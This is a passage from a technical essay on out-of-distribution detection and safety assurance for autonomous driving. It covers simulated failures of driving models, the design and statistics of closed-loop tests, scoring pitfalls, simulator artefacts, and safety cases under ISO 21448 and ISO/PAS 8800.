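A camera-based OOD detector might have trouble with the pictures for a related reason. Patches of a photographed road can have nearly the same features as real road, so their distance from the training data would be low. If the segmentation network labels them as road, image re-synthesis would generate road there too. LiDAR points would show an upright, flat surface, but TransFuser++ received LiDAR data and still drove into the wall.

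### When detection is not the problem

The simulator gave PlanT 2.0 the position of every object, so it did not have to detect anything. Its combined score still fell by 69.5% when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. In another example, TransFuser++ recognised a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed. An OOD alarm might have no effect if it is just one more input to a planner like these. It probably needs a separate rule that can slow or stop the car whatever the planner proposes.

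Some of the failures involved no unfamiliar object. SimLingo collided in 87% of the runs in which a group of pedestrians walked along its lane, although pedestrians are a known class. When the researchers removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to zero. A pixel-level detector has nothing to flag there because the change is a missing object. Prada also mentions reports from real roads of autonomous vehicles driving through stop signs in school zones. Stop signs are familiar objects, so distance to the training features will not reveal this problem either.

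Driving models can also overreact. On routes with harmless objects added beside the lane, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% more slowly, and PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox outside its path. An OOD monitor that flags every strange object, wherever it is, would make the same behaviour more likely.

### A closed-loop test for a combined detector

A team could test whether the second score is worth having by running the same car on paired routes, one ordinary and one altered. The car would drive each pair with no monitor, with the distance alone, with the second score alone and with both. All versions with a monitor should have the same false-alarm rate and the same braking rules. The team could then measure how many collisions each version prevents on the altered routes and how often it brakes unnecessarily on the ordinary ones.

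A hundred pairs can reveal only large differences. Suppose the combination succeeds on eight altered routes where the distance alone fails, and fails on two where the distance alone succeeds. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among those ten routes would occur about 11% of the time.

Measuring the rate of rare false stops takes even more driving. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) describes a careful protocol for closed-loop tests, with the same routes and random seeds for every model and 100 episodes each in familiar and changed conditions. But each episode lasts 200 steps at 30 frames per second, so 100 episodes total about 11 minutes of driving. Showing with 95% confidence that a car makes fewer than one false stop in 10 hours takes about 30 hours of driving without a false stop.

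The score also has to reward a correct stop. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) points out that when a gap is impassable, a correct stop in front of it looks the same as a failure. Suppose one car stops correctly halfway along a blocked route and scores 0.5. Another scrapes past the obstacle, finishes the route with a penalty factor of 0.65 and scores 0.65. A monitor that prevented the scrape would lower the score, so a team should record stops, collisions and clearances separately.

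Simulated images can also distort the results. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a generative simulator that can add uncommon animals and oversized objects to driving videos. Painting an object into the first frame often produced artefacts, because the simulator's map of the scene contained no matching object. An adapted version carried such objects into later frames more naturally. Any remaining artefacts are a serious concern when testing an OOD detector, because it might respond to them instead of the inserted object. One check is to insert familiar cars by the same procedure. If the detector flags those too, it is probably reacting to the insertion.

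### Making the case that the car is safe

ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a perception system fails to recognise an object. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to reduce the risk from hazardous ones to an acceptable level. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. For both standards, a high AP would be only one piece of evidence, because it is a poor indicator of whether the whole car responds safely.

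*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how OOD detection can contribute to a *safety case*, a structured argument with documented evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The argument applies only within the *operational design domain*, the conditions for which the developers designed the system, so the car has to detect when it leaves that domain.

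The operational design domain differs from the training data, as Hodge and colleagues illustrate with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may never have learned the European sign because the training set had too few examples. The way the developers trained the network may also have kept it from learning a sign that is well represented in the data.

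A distance score has a reasonable chance of flagging the first two signs if their features differ from those of familiar signs. It would probably miss the third, because the training set contains many features just like that sign's. An ensemble might help with the third sign if its members learned different things. This possible benefit is a reason to pair a distance score with an ensemble, but the experiments on unknown objects don't test for it.

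Faults in the vehicle can also cause a shift. In their review, Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that produce blurred images, mountings that wear out and vibrate, and software that reads a temperature in the wrong unit. A monitor for changed conditions may detect the blur, but the car needs to slow down if the cause is fog and needs repair if the cause is a faulty camera. Hodge and colleagues therefore ask developers to specify what should happen after each alert, both immediately and in the longer term.

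Developers would have to turn this into testable requirements. For example, they might require the car to detect 95% of unknown objects taller than 20 centimetres at 40 metres, in daylight and in rain, with no more than one unnecessary hard stop in a given number of hours. People independent of the development team should run the tests before deployment. Once the car is on the road, it should log alarms and any breach of the requirements, because a breach can invalidate the safety case.

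A log of alarms alone would not include the objects that both scores missed. A team can look for these by reviewing recordings of hard braking, driver interventions and disagreements with LiDAR, and checking both scores at those moments. The recordings can also supply new cases for the joint-miss test. If the team then retrains the encoder, it has to rebuild the stored features, refit the second detector and the threshold, and repeat the vehicle tests, because the old results came from a different detector.
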